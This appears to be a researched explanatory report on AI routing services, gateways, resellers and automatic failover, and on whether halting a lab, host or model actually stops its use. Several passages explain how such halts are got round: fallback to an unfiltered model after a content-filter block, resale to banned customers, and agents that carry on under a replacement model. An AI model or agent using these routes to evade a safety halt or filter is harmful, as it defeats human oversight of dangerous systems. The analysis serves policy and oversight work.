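# API routers, resellers and automatic failover when one AI provider is halted

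## From an application's request to the model that answers it

Most software that uses artificial intelligence does not contain an AI model. When a coding tool proposes a fix or a shop's help page drafts a reply, the program sends text over the internet to a computer that runs a large language model and receives the model's answer. The program and that computer communicate through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and answers. One company may train the model, another may run it, and sometimes a third only passes requests on. Many of these companies can send a request elsewhere if the first destination fails to answer.

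Businesses adopted this arrangement mainly for price and reliability. It also matters to anyone who wants to stop an AI service, whether a government, a court or the company that trained the model. Stopping one supplier may leave its users without AI, or may only move their requests to the remaining suppliers. The outcome depends on what stops and on the purpose of the halt.

### One request, step by step

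In OpenRouter's *Quickstart*, the introductory guide to the leading routing service, a sample request consists of an address, an API key, the name of a model and a message ("What is the meaning of life?"). The address determines whose computers receive the request. The API key is a secret string that identifies the account that pays, not the person making the request, so anyone with a copy can make requests at the account holder's expense.

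A program that uses this format can switch suppliers with few changes. A developer who built a program with OpenAI's software development kit can keep most of the code, replace OpenAI's address with OpenRouter's, supply an OpenRouter key, and choose among hundreds of models.

Suppose the program now asks for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic is the lab, the company that trains the model and controls its release. The program sends its request to OpenRouter, which is a router, a service that offers many models through one interface and picks a host for each request. A host runs the model on its own or rented computers and answers requests. To do this, it needs software and the model's weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. A lab can host its own models, as Anthropic does. OpenRouter passes the request to one of the hosts that offer Claude Fable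 5, and the answer returns along the same path. The host bills by the token, a word or piece of a word.

Each step has its own account. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, describe two ways of paying OpenRouter. A customer can buy credits for a 5.5% fee, and the host then deals with OpenRouter's account. Or the customer can bring a key from the host and pay OpenRouter 5% of the usual price, and the host then deals with the customer's account. The difference matters when somebody tries to bar a particular customer.

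Afterwards, the customer can look up who answered the request. OCaml's *Module Generation.Stats*, the documentation of a programming library that reads OpenRouter's records, lists separate fields for the model and the host, though the host field may be blank.

The chain can be shorter or longer than this. A program that calls Anthropic directly deals with one company that is both lab and host. An organisation may also do its own routing with a gateway, which is software that it runs or rents for its own applications. The setup guide for LiteLLM, one such gateway, shows how to register the single model name "claude-fable-5-1" with credentials for Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so that the application can use the same name whichever company answers. A request can also pass through both a gateway and a router. Cloudflare's *OpenRouter* page tells developers to replace OpenRouter's address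 with that of Cloudflare's gateway, after which each request passes through Cloudflare, then OpenRouter, then a host.

Some intermediaries operate without permission. A reseller, also called a relay, shadow API or transfer station, sells access that it has bought or taken from someone else's account, usually against the lab's rules. The host sees a valid key and a paying account, but can't see who wrote the message.

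### Why one model has two hosts and another has twenty

The number of places a request can go depends mostly on who holds the model's weights. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a usage study from OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, classes a model as open if its weights are public and as closed if it is available only through a restricted API. A closed-weight model therefore runs only where its lab allows. Anyone with enough suitable chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it without a contract or permission.

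Claude is closed-weight but widely sold. OpenRouter lists five routes to Claude Fable 5 and can switch among them automatically: Anthropic itself, Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex, Microsoft's Azure, and the Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business). These routes are less independent than their number suggests, because the company that sells a model may not be the one that operates it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Amazon handles login and billing on that platform while Anthropic runs the service. Amazon processes the data itself only on Bedrock. On the Azure route, Microsoft supplies the machines and bills the customer, but Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* identifies Anthropic as the operator. Anthropic therefore operates three of the five routes, and a failure in its operations could affect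 all three. Some routes on OpenRouter also require an account with the cloud company, so customers without one have fewer alternatives.

A lab's terms apply to its closed-weight model on every host. When AWS (2026) began selling the successor, Claude Fable 5.1, it told customers that Anthropic's extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply wherever the model is offered. OpenAI has fewer outlets. OpenRouter offers GPT-6 Astra Pro from two hosts, OpenAI and Azure. The standard GPT-6 Astra also became available on Amazon Bedrock in September 2026 (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Most closed-weight models have had only one host. Demirer and colleagues found that in the month to early December 2025, thirty had two hosts and a smaller group had three to five, while Google's Gemini models were available only from Google.

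OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, has 20 hosts on OpenRouter's *OpenAI* page for it, and Demirer and colleagues found some open-weight models with more. It is fairly small, with 117 billion parameters, and runs on a single high-end Nvidia chip. Larger models seem to have fewer hosts. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has 284 billion parameters and ten hosts on OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page for it. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers eight hosts for the larger V4 Pro. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and these also differ in age and popularity, but the cost of hardware probably makes some difference.

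Many companies can host the same open-weight model, but often only one does. Of the open-weight models that Demirer and colleagues tracked in late 2025, 137 had a single host, 32 had two, and only 14 had ten or more. If a model's only host quits, another company can still take over without the lab's consent, which isn't possible with a closed-weight model.

Hosts of the same model can also differ in the service they provide. The programmer Simon Willison described a case from 2025 in which gpt-oss-120b scored lower on a test when Azure ran it. Azure's outdated serving software ignored the setting for how hard the model should reason, so every request ran at medium effort. Microsoft has since fixed this. Of the 20 hosts now offering the model on OpenRouter, 17 let it call outside tools, which many applications depend on. A customer who restricts OpenRouter to European hosts has only one for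 gpt-oss-120b, Amazon Bedrock, and if it is down, OpenRouter returns an error instead of sending the request outside Europe.

### How many hosts and models there are

The best-known figures come from Demirer and colleagues, who collected OpenRouter's listings over time. They counted 27 hosts in November 2024, 39 by February 2025, 48 by April and 90 by December. Over 2025 the number of models rose from 253 to 651. These totals count everything that had ever been listed, including some models that had since been removed. Aubakirova and colleagues, who had OpenRouter's internal data, report over 300 active models from more than 60 hosts in 2025.

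Today OpenRouter advertises more than 80 hosts and more than 600 models. A somewhat older copy of its *Providers* list, also from 2026, has 73 entries, two of them for Google. The live number of hosts has therefore grown since 2025, but by much less than comparing 27 with 90 would suggest.

The growth came mainly from open-weight models. By December 2025 the listings had included 434 open-weight models from 75 labs and 217 closed-weight models from 10 labs. The number of closed-weight labs had not changed since April. But Aubakirova and colleagues found that open-weight models handled only about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, so most traffic was going to closed-weight models, which had few hosts, all controlled by the model's lab.

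The hosts are also subject to different governments. A little over half of the 73 entries list the United States as their country, and others list Singapore, China, France, the Netherlands, Sweden, Israel or Indonesia. An American order to stop serving an open-weight model would directly bind many of its hosts, but whether others had to stop would depend on their own governments.

### Four kinds of halt

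"Provider" is the everyday word for labs, hosts and routers alike, and "halting a provider" can accordingly mean quite different events.

In the mildest case, one host stops serving one model or all of its models. On 30 October 2026 the hosting company Doubleword shut down its gpt-oss-120b service. Doubleword's *GPT OSS 120B* page directs customers to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or to Google's Gemma 4 if they need a model from an American developer. Customers who wanted to keep using gpt-oss-120b could switch to another host. An outage at a lab's own service is the same kind of halt. If Anthropic's computers fail, people will report that Claude is down, but Amazon may still serve Claude through Bedrock.

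A lab can instead withdraw one model everywhere. For a closed-weight model, this means ending the service at every host that has a contract for it. Labs routinely do this when they retire old models, and they give plenty of warning. For example, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page promises customers that the model will not reach its end of life before September 2027 and will have a legacy period of at least six months. A withdrawal for safety or legal reasons might come without notice. For an open-weight model, the lab can close its own service and ask other hosts to do the same, but it cannot recall copies of the weights.

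A lab may also stop all its models, for example because it has gone bankrupt or a regulator has ordered it to close. Customers then lose the easiest substitute, an older or smaller model from the same lab that they can reach with the same API key. They need an account with another lab, or a router that already has one.

In the last kind, a lab or host bars certain customers, perhaps one company or everyone in one country, and continues to serve the rest. Because the model is still running, a barred customer can use it through any account that the ban has missed.

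### Three purposes, and the ways round

Customers have three main ways around a halt. Host failover sends the request to another host of the same model. Model fallback sends it to a different model. Resale sends it through someone else's account. Whether any of these defeats a halt depends on why it was ordered.

Suppose a lab discovers that its newest model gives real help with making a biological weapon, and withdraws it everywhere. Thousands of programs fall back to a rival lab's model, which can't give that help. The halt has worked, because nobody can use the dangerous model. It would have failed if only one host had stopped serving the model and the programs had switched to another host that still offered it, or if the rival's model had been just as dangerous.

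A government might instead order the same withdrawal to reduce overall AI use, either to slow job losses or to save electricity. The same programs would make the same switch, and AI would answer about as many requests as before. The rerouting, which was harmless in the first case, would therefore defeat the purpose of the order.

In a third case, the lab closes the accounts of a company that has been using its model for fraud. The company buys access to the same model from a reseller and continues, so the ban completely fails to deny it AI. The purchase would matter little to a government that wanted to cut total use, because one customer's requests are a tiny share of it. Model fallback could serve the company nearly as well, unless the rival lab had also banned it.

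The table below shows what each of the three workarounds can do in each of the four halts. "Same" means that the workaround can restore access to the halted model itself. Model fallback never can, because by definition it switches to a different model. A reseller cannot either once a lab has withdrawn a closed-weight model from every host. Anything still sold under the old name is then almost certainly a different model, and selling it that way is known as undisclosed substitution.

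| Halt | Host failover | Model fallback | Resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host stops | Same, if another host runs the model | Substitute | Same, through an account at another host |
| A lab withdraws one model everywhere | Closed-weight: nothing. Open-weight: same | Substitute, perhaps from the same lab | Closed-weight: substitute. Open-weight: same |
| A lab stops all its models | Closed-weight: nothing. Open-weight: same | Substitute, usually from another lab | Closed-weight: substitute. Open-weight: same |
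| A lab or host bars certain customers | Same, if another host accepts them | Substitute, if its supplier accepts them | Same |

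## How routing services switch between hosts and models

According to OpenRouter's reliability guide, the service switches hosts by default but switches models only if the customer has supplied a list of alternatives. The loss of one host can therefore go unnoticed, but the withdrawal of a whole model breaks most applications that have no list.

### The published rule and a worked example

OpenRouter's *Models & Routing* describes how the service chose hosts until late October 2026. The router first moved any host with significant outages in the last 30 seconds to the back of the queue. It then picked one of the cheapest stable hosts at random, with each host's chance proportional to the inverse square of its price, and kept the others as backups.

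Suppose three hosts run the same model. A charges $1 per million tokens, B charges $2 and C charges $3, and B has just had a few outages. The router tries B last and weights the other two by the inverse square of their prices, so A's weight is 1/1² = 1 and C's is 1/3² = 1/9. A's chance of getting the request first is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/9), or 90%, and C's is 10%. If A fails, the router tries C, and if C fails too, it tries B.

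Squaring the price strongly favours cheap hosts. With plain 1/price weights, A would get 75% of the requests and C 25%. If B had been healthy, the squared weights would have given A, B and C about 73%, 18% and 8%.

Suppose that A shuts down for good while B is still unstable. At first, nine in ten requests still go to A and fail, and the router passes each of them to C. Once the router has registered A's outage, it sends every request to C first. Customers who were paying an average of $1.20 per million tokens now pay $3. When B has gone 30 seconds without trouble, it rejoins the draw with a weight of 1/4 against C's 1/9. B then gets 69% of the requests and C gets 31%, and the average price falls to about $2.31.

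So the halt has nearly doubled the price, but every customer still has the same model if B and C can handle the extra work. They may not be able to, because C's share went from 10% to 100% almost at once, and a host in that position may start turning requests away.

Next, suppose that the lab withdraws the model, which is closed-weight, and all three hosts stop serving it. The router has no other host to try, so a customer who requested only this model gets an error. If the customer listed a second model, the router sends the request to that one, choosing among its hosts in the same way. The sample list in OpenRouter's guide puts OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini after Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, so if Anthropic withdrew Sonnet 4.6, a request using this list would go to OpenAI's model.

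The one exception is customers who let OpenRouter's Auto Router choose a model for each request. OpenRouter released a new version on 6 November 2026 that takes the health of hosts into account. These customers have no fallback list, but they should still get an answer as long as one of the models they allow is working.

### The rule since October 2026

OpenRouter used to send most traffic to the cheapest host. On 28 October 2026 it announced a replacement rule that balances price against speed and reliability. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the router now estimates what a good response would cost at each host. It measures the price customers end up paying, the output speed and the wait before output starts. It also tracks how often the host rejects requests or fails, and whether the model's tool calls come back in the right format. Hosts close to the best share most of the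 traffic, and those far behind get a little so that the router can detect any improvement.

OpenRouter gives no formula for these shares, so the example no longer has an exact answer. If C is much faster than A, it might even get more requests. The two halts would still end the same way, because a host that fails far more often than its rivals gets no traffic until it recovers, and the router sends each retry to one of the remaining hosts.

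Switching hosts in the middle of a conversation adds a small cost. Hosts can cache text they have already processed, which makes follow-up requests cheaper, so OpenRouter normally sends those requests to the same host. If that host stops, the next one has to process the conversation from the beginning.

### Which errors move a request

Errors other than outages can also cause a router to redirect a request. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists four triggers for trying the next model: downtime, rate limits (a host's cap on requests in a given period), input too long for the model, and a block by a content filter. According to the same page, any error can trigger a fallback by default, but OpenRouter's reliability guide excludes malformed requests, which would presumably fail anywhere.

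| What goes wrong | Does the router try another host of the same model? | Does it try the next model on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| The host is down | Yes | If every host fails |
| The host has reached its rate limit | Yes | If every host fails |
| The input is too long for the model | No | Yes |
| A content filter blocks the request | No | Yes |
| The request is malformed | No | No |
| The host returns a bad answer marked as a success | No | No |
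| The last model on the list fails | No | No, the customer gets the error |

The content-filter row matters for halts made for safety reasons. If a lab blocks a request because it looks dangerous, the block prompts the router to send the request to a different lab's model. OpenRouter's guide recommends an unfiltered model as the fallback, and its sample code lists MythoMax, a small open-weight model, as the fallback for Claude Sonnet. The filter still keeps the lab's own model from helping, which may be enough if the substitute is much weaker. If the model declines in ordinary words, the router counts the refusal as a successful answer and does not try another model.

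Keeping a long list of fallback models adds little cost, because the customer pays the price of whichever model answers. The response includes that model's name. OpenRouter does not charge for failed requests, although it acknowledges reports from users that they were charged for some rate-limit errors and partial answers.

Customers can also exclude a host, set the order in which hosts are tried, allow only certain hosts or turn failover off, usually for legal or contractual reasons. Like the limit to European hosts, these settings can leave a customer with a single host and no backup. A halt of one host can therefore cut off the customers with the strictest settings while others stay connected.

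### Gateways that organisations run themselves

An organisation that runs a gateway writes the routing rules itself. Envoy AI Gateway, an open-source program, works from a ranked list of hosts. Its *Provider Fallback* page gives a sample configuration in which the first host always fails and the second is Amazon Bedrock. The gateway tries each rank once, for up to 30 seconds. It moves to the next if it can't connect or if the host returns error code 500, the general code for a server fault.

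The sample omits code 429 ("too many requests") and the codes for a closed account. If an operator copied it unchanged, a host that was full or had barred the organisation would not trigger the switch.

LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier, has more of these features built in. According to LiteLLM, it can temporarily stop sending requests to a failing host, and its optional health checks can remove a host that is down before any user's request reaches it. After a set number of retries, it moves to another model. LiteLLM's *Fallback Management* describes separate lists of substitute models for general errors, over-long input and content-policy errors. In its sample list, failed requests for GPT-6 Luna go first to GPT-6.1 Sol and then to Claude Sonnet 5. If OpenAI stopped all its models, GPT-6.1 Sol would fail too, and Claude Sonnet 5 would answer.

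More importantly, OpenRouter already has accounts with the AI companies, while the operator of a gateway has to get a key from each company before the halt. OpenRouter can also detect outages from failed requests across all its customers, whereas a gateway has only its own organisation's traffic and checks.

### How much hosts of the same model differ

Host failover works well only if a model's hosts are about equally good, which they are for easy tasks but not for all hard ones. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models through a public router. The researchers fixed the host for each request and turned failover off, so they knew which host had produced each answer. They repeated the measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round.

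Every host of every model scored 100% on text classification. On multi-step maths problems, the 11 hosts of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75%. That range is probably imprecise because the probes were small, but He and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks with 100 or 150 questions per host, which confirmed that some hosts had serious faults. One host of the same Llama model did about as well as its rivals on general knowledge but far worse on multi-step reasoning, so a router that tested only general knowledge would have missed the problem.

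Hosts' prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 8.8, and their response times by a factor of up to 68. Expensive hosts were usually faster, with a median correlation of −0.61 between price and delay. Price had almost no correlation with accuracy (+0.05) or availability (0.00). In 5 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the cheapest host scored more than five percentage points below the best one. This is a weakness in the old inverse-square rule, which favoured cheap hosts and took no account of accuracy. When a host halts, customers switched to another host of the same model may get noticeably worse answers, or better ones if the halted host was faulty.

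The best choice also changes over time. In the study by He and colleagues, the cheapest host that was both accurate and available changed in 4 of 17 comparable cases between the first and second rounds, and in 2 of 18 between the second and third. Prices rarely moved, but hosts recovered from outages, hit rate limits, dropped out or slipped in quality.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses real traffic instead of test questions. The data are requests made in the last three months of 2025 through AI Ping, a service that covered 29 hosts and drew most of its traffic from China. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had 23 hosts. Most hosts of popular models charged close to the official price, unlike those in the other study, but they differed widely in reliability. Some hosts handled more than a million calls and were slow on fewer than 0.3% of them,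 while others had less traffic and were slow on nearly 5%. The paper does not disclose what counts as slow, so these figures are better for comparing hosts than for judging how long users waited. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping.

Their findings on error codes are more worrying for failover. Some hosts sent an empty reply or an error message under code 200, which means success. Others reported their own failures under code 400, which means the customer's request was faulty. A router that relied on these codes would deliver the empty reply as an answer, or return the 400 error to the customer without trying another host. Li and colleagues rate the false successes as very common but publish no counts.

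Request formats also limit the choice of hosts. In a test of 18 hosts, the average model was available in OpenAI's format from 12.2 hosts and in Anthropic's from only 3.6. An application that calls hosts directly in Anthropic's format therefore has far fewer to choose from.

Routers can correct some of this by testing hosts themselves. Oliva (2026), in *Auto Exacto*, reported that OpenRouter's hand-picked list of good hosts had scored 10–20% higher than its default routing on two benchmarks of tool use. OpenRouter has since automated the selection, and by default it now moves weak hosts down the order for every request that involves outside tools. According to *Auto Exacto*, it tests hosts on graduate-level science questions and simulated conversations with airline customers. A host loses its place if its score over the last 32 days drops more than two standard deviations below a baseline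 from roughly the first three weeks of testing. This should catch a host that has become much worse at these tasks, but it may miss one with other faults.

### When the router itself fails

In August 2025 OpenRouter's database went down for about 50 minutes. An OpenRouter employee wrote on Hacker News that the API failed because the router could no longer look up users and their credit. Customers lost access to every model they reached through OpenRouter, even models whose hosts were working normally. Fallback lists failed too, as OpenRouter acknowledges, because the router has to be running to use them.

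A similar weakness caused two more outages the following winter. OpenRouter (2026) reported that its service failed for 38 minutes on 17 February 2026 and for 35 minutes on 19 February. An outside caching service, which OpenRouter used to check API keys quickly, dropped its connections. When the cache came back it was empty, so every request needed a lookup in the database, which couldn't keep up. In the first outage, about 20% of requests failed for 13 minutes, and then 80–90% failed for another 25.

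Many customers saw the message "User not found", and some wasted time checking their own keys. An application with its own backup plan might also have treated the outage as a problem with its account. OpenRouter now reports such failures as "service unavailable" and has added protections against a repeat. According to OpenRouter's *Scheduled Database Maintenance*, customers could expect model requests to keep working during half an hour of planned work on 5 July 2026, so the router had probably become less dependent on its database by then.

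An organisation that runs its own gateway avoids these shared outages, but it has to trust the gateway's software. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public library of Python packages. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers had probably got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in preparing its releases. FutureSearch first reported the attack to PyPI, and its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes code that stole credentials and spread through clusters of servers.

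A gateway is an attractive target because it may hold keys for every lab and host the organisation uses. A thief can use or sell the keys, and once the organisation cancels them, its applications lose access until it installs new ones. The backup accounts that protect against a halt at one lab can therefore all fail at the same time.

It is unclear how many organisations lost keys. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) cites 95 million downloads of LiteLLM in the preceding month. At that rate, there would be nearly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes, but many of these would have been older versions or repeated automatic installations. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, were safe because the image uses fixed versions of its components.

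### How much traffic passes through routers

OpenRouter gave its volume as 100 trillion tokens a month in a guide that was online in June 2026. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund (2026), of the research firm Sacra, estimated about 250 trillion a month for the summer, or nearly 100 million tokens a second. Growth may explain much of the gap, since Asplund also found that volume had nearly tripled since March. Asplund put OpenRouter's annualized revenue in July at $140 million. With a fee of about 5%, that implies that customers were spending nearly $3 billion a year on models through OpenRouter.

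No total for all AI traffic seems to have been published, so the share that passes through routers is unknown. OpenRouter's count omits other gateways, such as those of Vercel and Kong, so the 250 trillion is best read as a minimum for routed traffic. It is probably a small part of all AI traffic, because the count also omits companies that buy directly from a lab or cloud provider, and chat products such as ChatGPT when they call their own lab's models.

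Asplund found that Chinese open-weight models grew from about 2% of OpenRouter's usage in mid-2025 to more than half by mid-2026. In late 2025, all open-weight models together made up about a third. Most of OpenRouter's tokens now go to open-weight models, so host failover could keep much of this traffic on the same model even if the lab that developed it shut down.

In August 2026 OpenRouter agreed to join the payments company Stripe. Since 16 November, OpenRouter has also routed chat requests for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, so an OpenRouter outage can now affect developers who have no account with it.

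## Failover inside applications, and how many have it

An application that calls a lab or host directly has no router to redirect its requests. Its developers can write their own failover, using methods developed for other online services long before large language models. Few seem to have done so, and those who have may find that the replacement model behaves differently.

### Retries, circuit breakers and the next provider

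An application usually sets a timeout, a fixed time after which it stops waiting, because a failed service may never reply. It then retries, doubling the delay after each failure: one second, then two, then four. Programmers add a random amount to each delay so that programs that failed together don't all retry together. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that use several AI providers, describes a test in which 100 agents met the same simulated fault and retried at the same times, so each round of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit. Random delays of up to eight seconds would have spread the requests out to 12 or 13 per second.

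Retries deal with one request at a time, while a circuit breaker counts failures across all requests to a service. After perhaps five failures in a row, it blocks further calls for a minute and then lets one test request through. If the test succeeds, normal traffic resumes; otherwise the block continues. While the block lasts, the application goes straight to the next provider on its list.

If a host stops responding and the application has a 30-second timeout and makes three retries, each request waits 127 seconds (four timeouts plus seven seconds of delays between retries) before the application tries another provider. Few users would wait that long. With a circuit breaker, only the first few requests are delayed this way.

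In practice, failover inside applications mostly handles brief overloads. *State of AI Engineering* (2026) draws on records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software. In February 2026, 5% of these customers' calls to language models failed, and 60% of the failures were rate-limit errors. In March, 2% of calls failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of the failures.

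### Errors that waiting cannot fix

A rate-limit error (code 429) or a server fault (codes in the 500s) may clear up within seconds, so it makes sense to wait and retry. If a lab has withdrawn the model, the host typically returns code 404 ("not found") for every request. A closed account or a ban usually produces code 401 or 403, which waiting won't fix either. An application that treats all errors as overloads will retry a withdrawn model several times, give up, and do the same for the next user.

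Hermes Agent, an AI agent from Nous Research, retries after error codes 429, 500, 502 and 503, and changes models only when its retries run out, according to the company's *Provider Runtime Resolution*. After codes 401, 403 and 404, it changes models immediately. Most halts of a whole model or customer would fall into the second group, so software that makes this distinction could get past them within seconds.

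Some applications hide the error instead of acting on it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied how open-source projects replaced models that their labs had shut down, and found silent failures in 8% of the cases that human reviewers confirmed. The software had responded to the error by showing a polite apology, returning an empty result or switching to demonstration mode. A program for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Developers of these applications may not learn for weeks that the model has been shut down.

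Changing the model's name may not be enough, because the new model may reject settings that the old one accepted, such as the limit on answer length. About 7.5% of the commits (saved changes to a project's code) in Kim's dataset mention changes of this kind. The host usually reports a rejected setting as a faulty request, so an untested fallback can fail when it takes over.

### What carries over to another lab's model

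Software can translate the format of a request automatically, but some parts of an application depend on one lab's model or one host's computers.

| Part of the application | Under another lab's model |
|---|---|
| Conversation so far | Carries over if the application keeps its own copy |
| Tool calls (the model's requests to run a command or search) | Carry over once software has converted them to the new format |
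| The model's hidden reasoning | Lost |
| Cached context | Lost, as in any change of host |
| Prompts | Still run, but may produce different results |
| Fine-tuned version (a model given extra training on the customer's data) | Lost, so the customer must train a new one |
| Safety settings | The new lab's filters and refusals apply |

*ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated failures in 750 conversations and asked the replacement model about a fact from an earlier message. The model answered correctly in 99.2% of cases when it received the whole conversation, and almost never when it received only the last message. The second result was certain in advance, because the test was written to discard the earlier messages. The paper presents sending only the last message as standard practice at gateways such as LiteLLM, but it also reports that LiteLLM forwards the identical request,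 which normally includes the full conversation. Pandey and Singh both work for a company that sells a competing gateway. For most applications, losing the conversation is probably a minor risk.

Hidden reasoning is harder to move to another provider. Several labs keep their models' reasoning secret or return it only in encrypted form. Hermes Agent can store encrypted reasoning from OpenAI's coding service and return it with later requests. If the service rejects the reasoning, the program deletes it and tries again. A model from another lab would have to work from the visible answers and tool results.

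Most calls had no caching savings to lose in a failover. Datadog found that only 28% of calls to models that support caching had used any cached text.

The most troublesome change may be in the answers. When the hosting company Groq retired Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, it named OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a replacement. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, compared the two models on 50 cases that each model had to approve or decline. The old model approved 46% and the new one 12%. They disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of those the new model declined what the old one had approved. Repeated runs of the same model rarely changed a decision, so random variation can't explain the gap. Different settings might explain part of it, since gpt-oss-120b was allowed to write longer answers. A company that switched automatically would have seen far fewer approvals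 without getting any errors.

For some work, it may be better not to switch at all. When Anthropic's most capable models became unavailable in June 2026, the research firm Gartner advised companies to pause any work that could not tolerate changes in quality, safety behaviour or tool use.

How much code developers must change depends on what they have built. In Kim's study, 78% of the applications only sent prompts and used the answers, and the median migration added six lines. The median was 63 lines for agents, 155 for applications that search a store of documents and 693 for those with a fine-tuned model. Most of these projects moved to a newer model from the same lab, so moving to another lab might well take more work.

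### Changing models in the middle of a task

A halt can interrupt work in progress. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well one model continues what another began, though most were designed to cut costs or study routine switching.

Switching models during an ordinary conversation has modest effects. *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of nine models from several labs, with one model conducting the conversation and another writing only the final answer. On a test of following accumulated instructions, the second model's success rate ranged from 8 percentage points lower to 13 points higher than when it wrote the whole conversation itself. The largest gain came when GPT-5 nano, a small model, took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A quarter of the 72 switches on this test had a statistically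 significant effect, far more than chance would produce. These figures measure how well a model continues from another model's text, not how much users lose when a better model becomes unavailable.

Switching models does more harm in long programming tasks. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran 58,000 attempts at real software problems, most with a change of model partway through. Working alone, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 solved 55% of the problems and the stronger Opus 4.7 solved 76%. When Haiku took over from Opus, it solved 66% with a full record of the work so far and 61% with only the edited files.

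The result was the opposite when Opus took over from Haiku. Opus solved 69% of the problems with Haiku's full record and 72% with only the edited files. It would have solved 79% by starting from scratch, which would also have cost less than continuing with the full record. Two OpenAI models showed the same pattern in problems solved, but continuing with the full record was cheaper than starting again. So a halted model's record is worth keeping if a weaker model takes over, but a stronger replacement may do better to start again. The models in each pair came from the same lab, so these results don't measure any extra difficulty in moving between labs.

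*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested handing tasks from one lab's model to another's. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began a set of difficult programming tasks, and Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a powerful personal computer, finished them. Sol alone solved 68% of the tasks. The pair solved 57% when Qwen took over at the 30% point, and 67% when it took over at the 60% point. When Kimi K3, another strong model, started the tasks instead of Sol, the pair nearly matched Kimi's own score even if Qwen took over before halfway.

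By the later point, the stronger model had usually written and tested a working draft, leaving mainly repairs and checks. Li and colleagues could choose when to switch models, but a halt would interrupt some tasks near the end and others at the start, so the average loss would fall between these results.

Good notes also help a successor model take over. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a Qwen model at 181 points in its programming work and gave the job to a successor. Given only the files, Mistral's Devstral solved 34% of the tasks in a median of 175 steps. With a full log of the earlier work, it solved 49% in a median of 73. Across three successor models, logs or written summaries reduced steps by 20–59%. About a third of the jobs were already complete when interrupted, so the success rates partly measure whether the successor left good work alone.

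An application that stores its own record of a task can therefore recover much of the work when a model is halted. If only the provider holds the record, the replacement model has to reconstruct it.

### Agents that continue under a different model

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model, carries out the actions the model specifies, such as editing a file or sending a message, and returns the results to it. The program, not the model, usually holds the instructions, the memory of earlier work and the permissions to use accounts and tools.

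Hermes Agent accepts a list of fallback models from different providers. When the first model fails, the program replaces the model, address and key inside the running agent, resets its retry count and continues from where it was. Scheduled jobs, which run unattended, can use the same list unless their owner has set them to use a particular model. Helper agents started by the main agent don't receive the list, so a halt could still stop part of a larger job. Nous Research lists around 30 possible providers, including programs that run open-weight models on the user's own computer. A halt at a lab or hosting company can't stop those local models.

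Halting a model therefore doesn't necessarily halt the agents that use it. Replacing the model can remove a danger in the model itself, but if the problem is the agent's instructions, such as an order to defraud people, the new model may carry them out with the same accounts and tools. To stop such an agent, somebody has to shut down the program, cancel its permissions or switch it to a model that refuses the instructions.

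The replacement model also reads the previous model's work. Khraishi and colleagues found that models sometimes stayed consistent with a predecessor's answers even when the correct information was available to them. A new model might likewise continue a harmful plan the halted model had begun, although the study tested only harmless questions.

### What developers did when models were retired

Labs regularly retire models, and each retirement shows on a small scale what happens when a model disappears. Kim searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for commits between 2024 and 2026 that replaced retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The search returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. A program matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of these involved models that had already been shut down.

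Two people then checked a sample of 300 matches and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. Most of the others were updates to lists of models or unrelated changes. Kim used their judgements to correct the main estimates. The corrected estimate is that 82% of migrations came after the shutdown date (95% confidence interval 79–84%). The median migration came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the lab's announcement.

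About a third of all migrations were repairs made after the model had gone, so the 82% figure does not mean that 82% of the applications broke. Of the genuine migrations after shutdown, the reviewers classed 40% as repairs to working products, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault, and 14% as tidying of model lists. Some of the projects not classed as repairs may have been out of use, or their developers may have fixed a fault without mentioning it.

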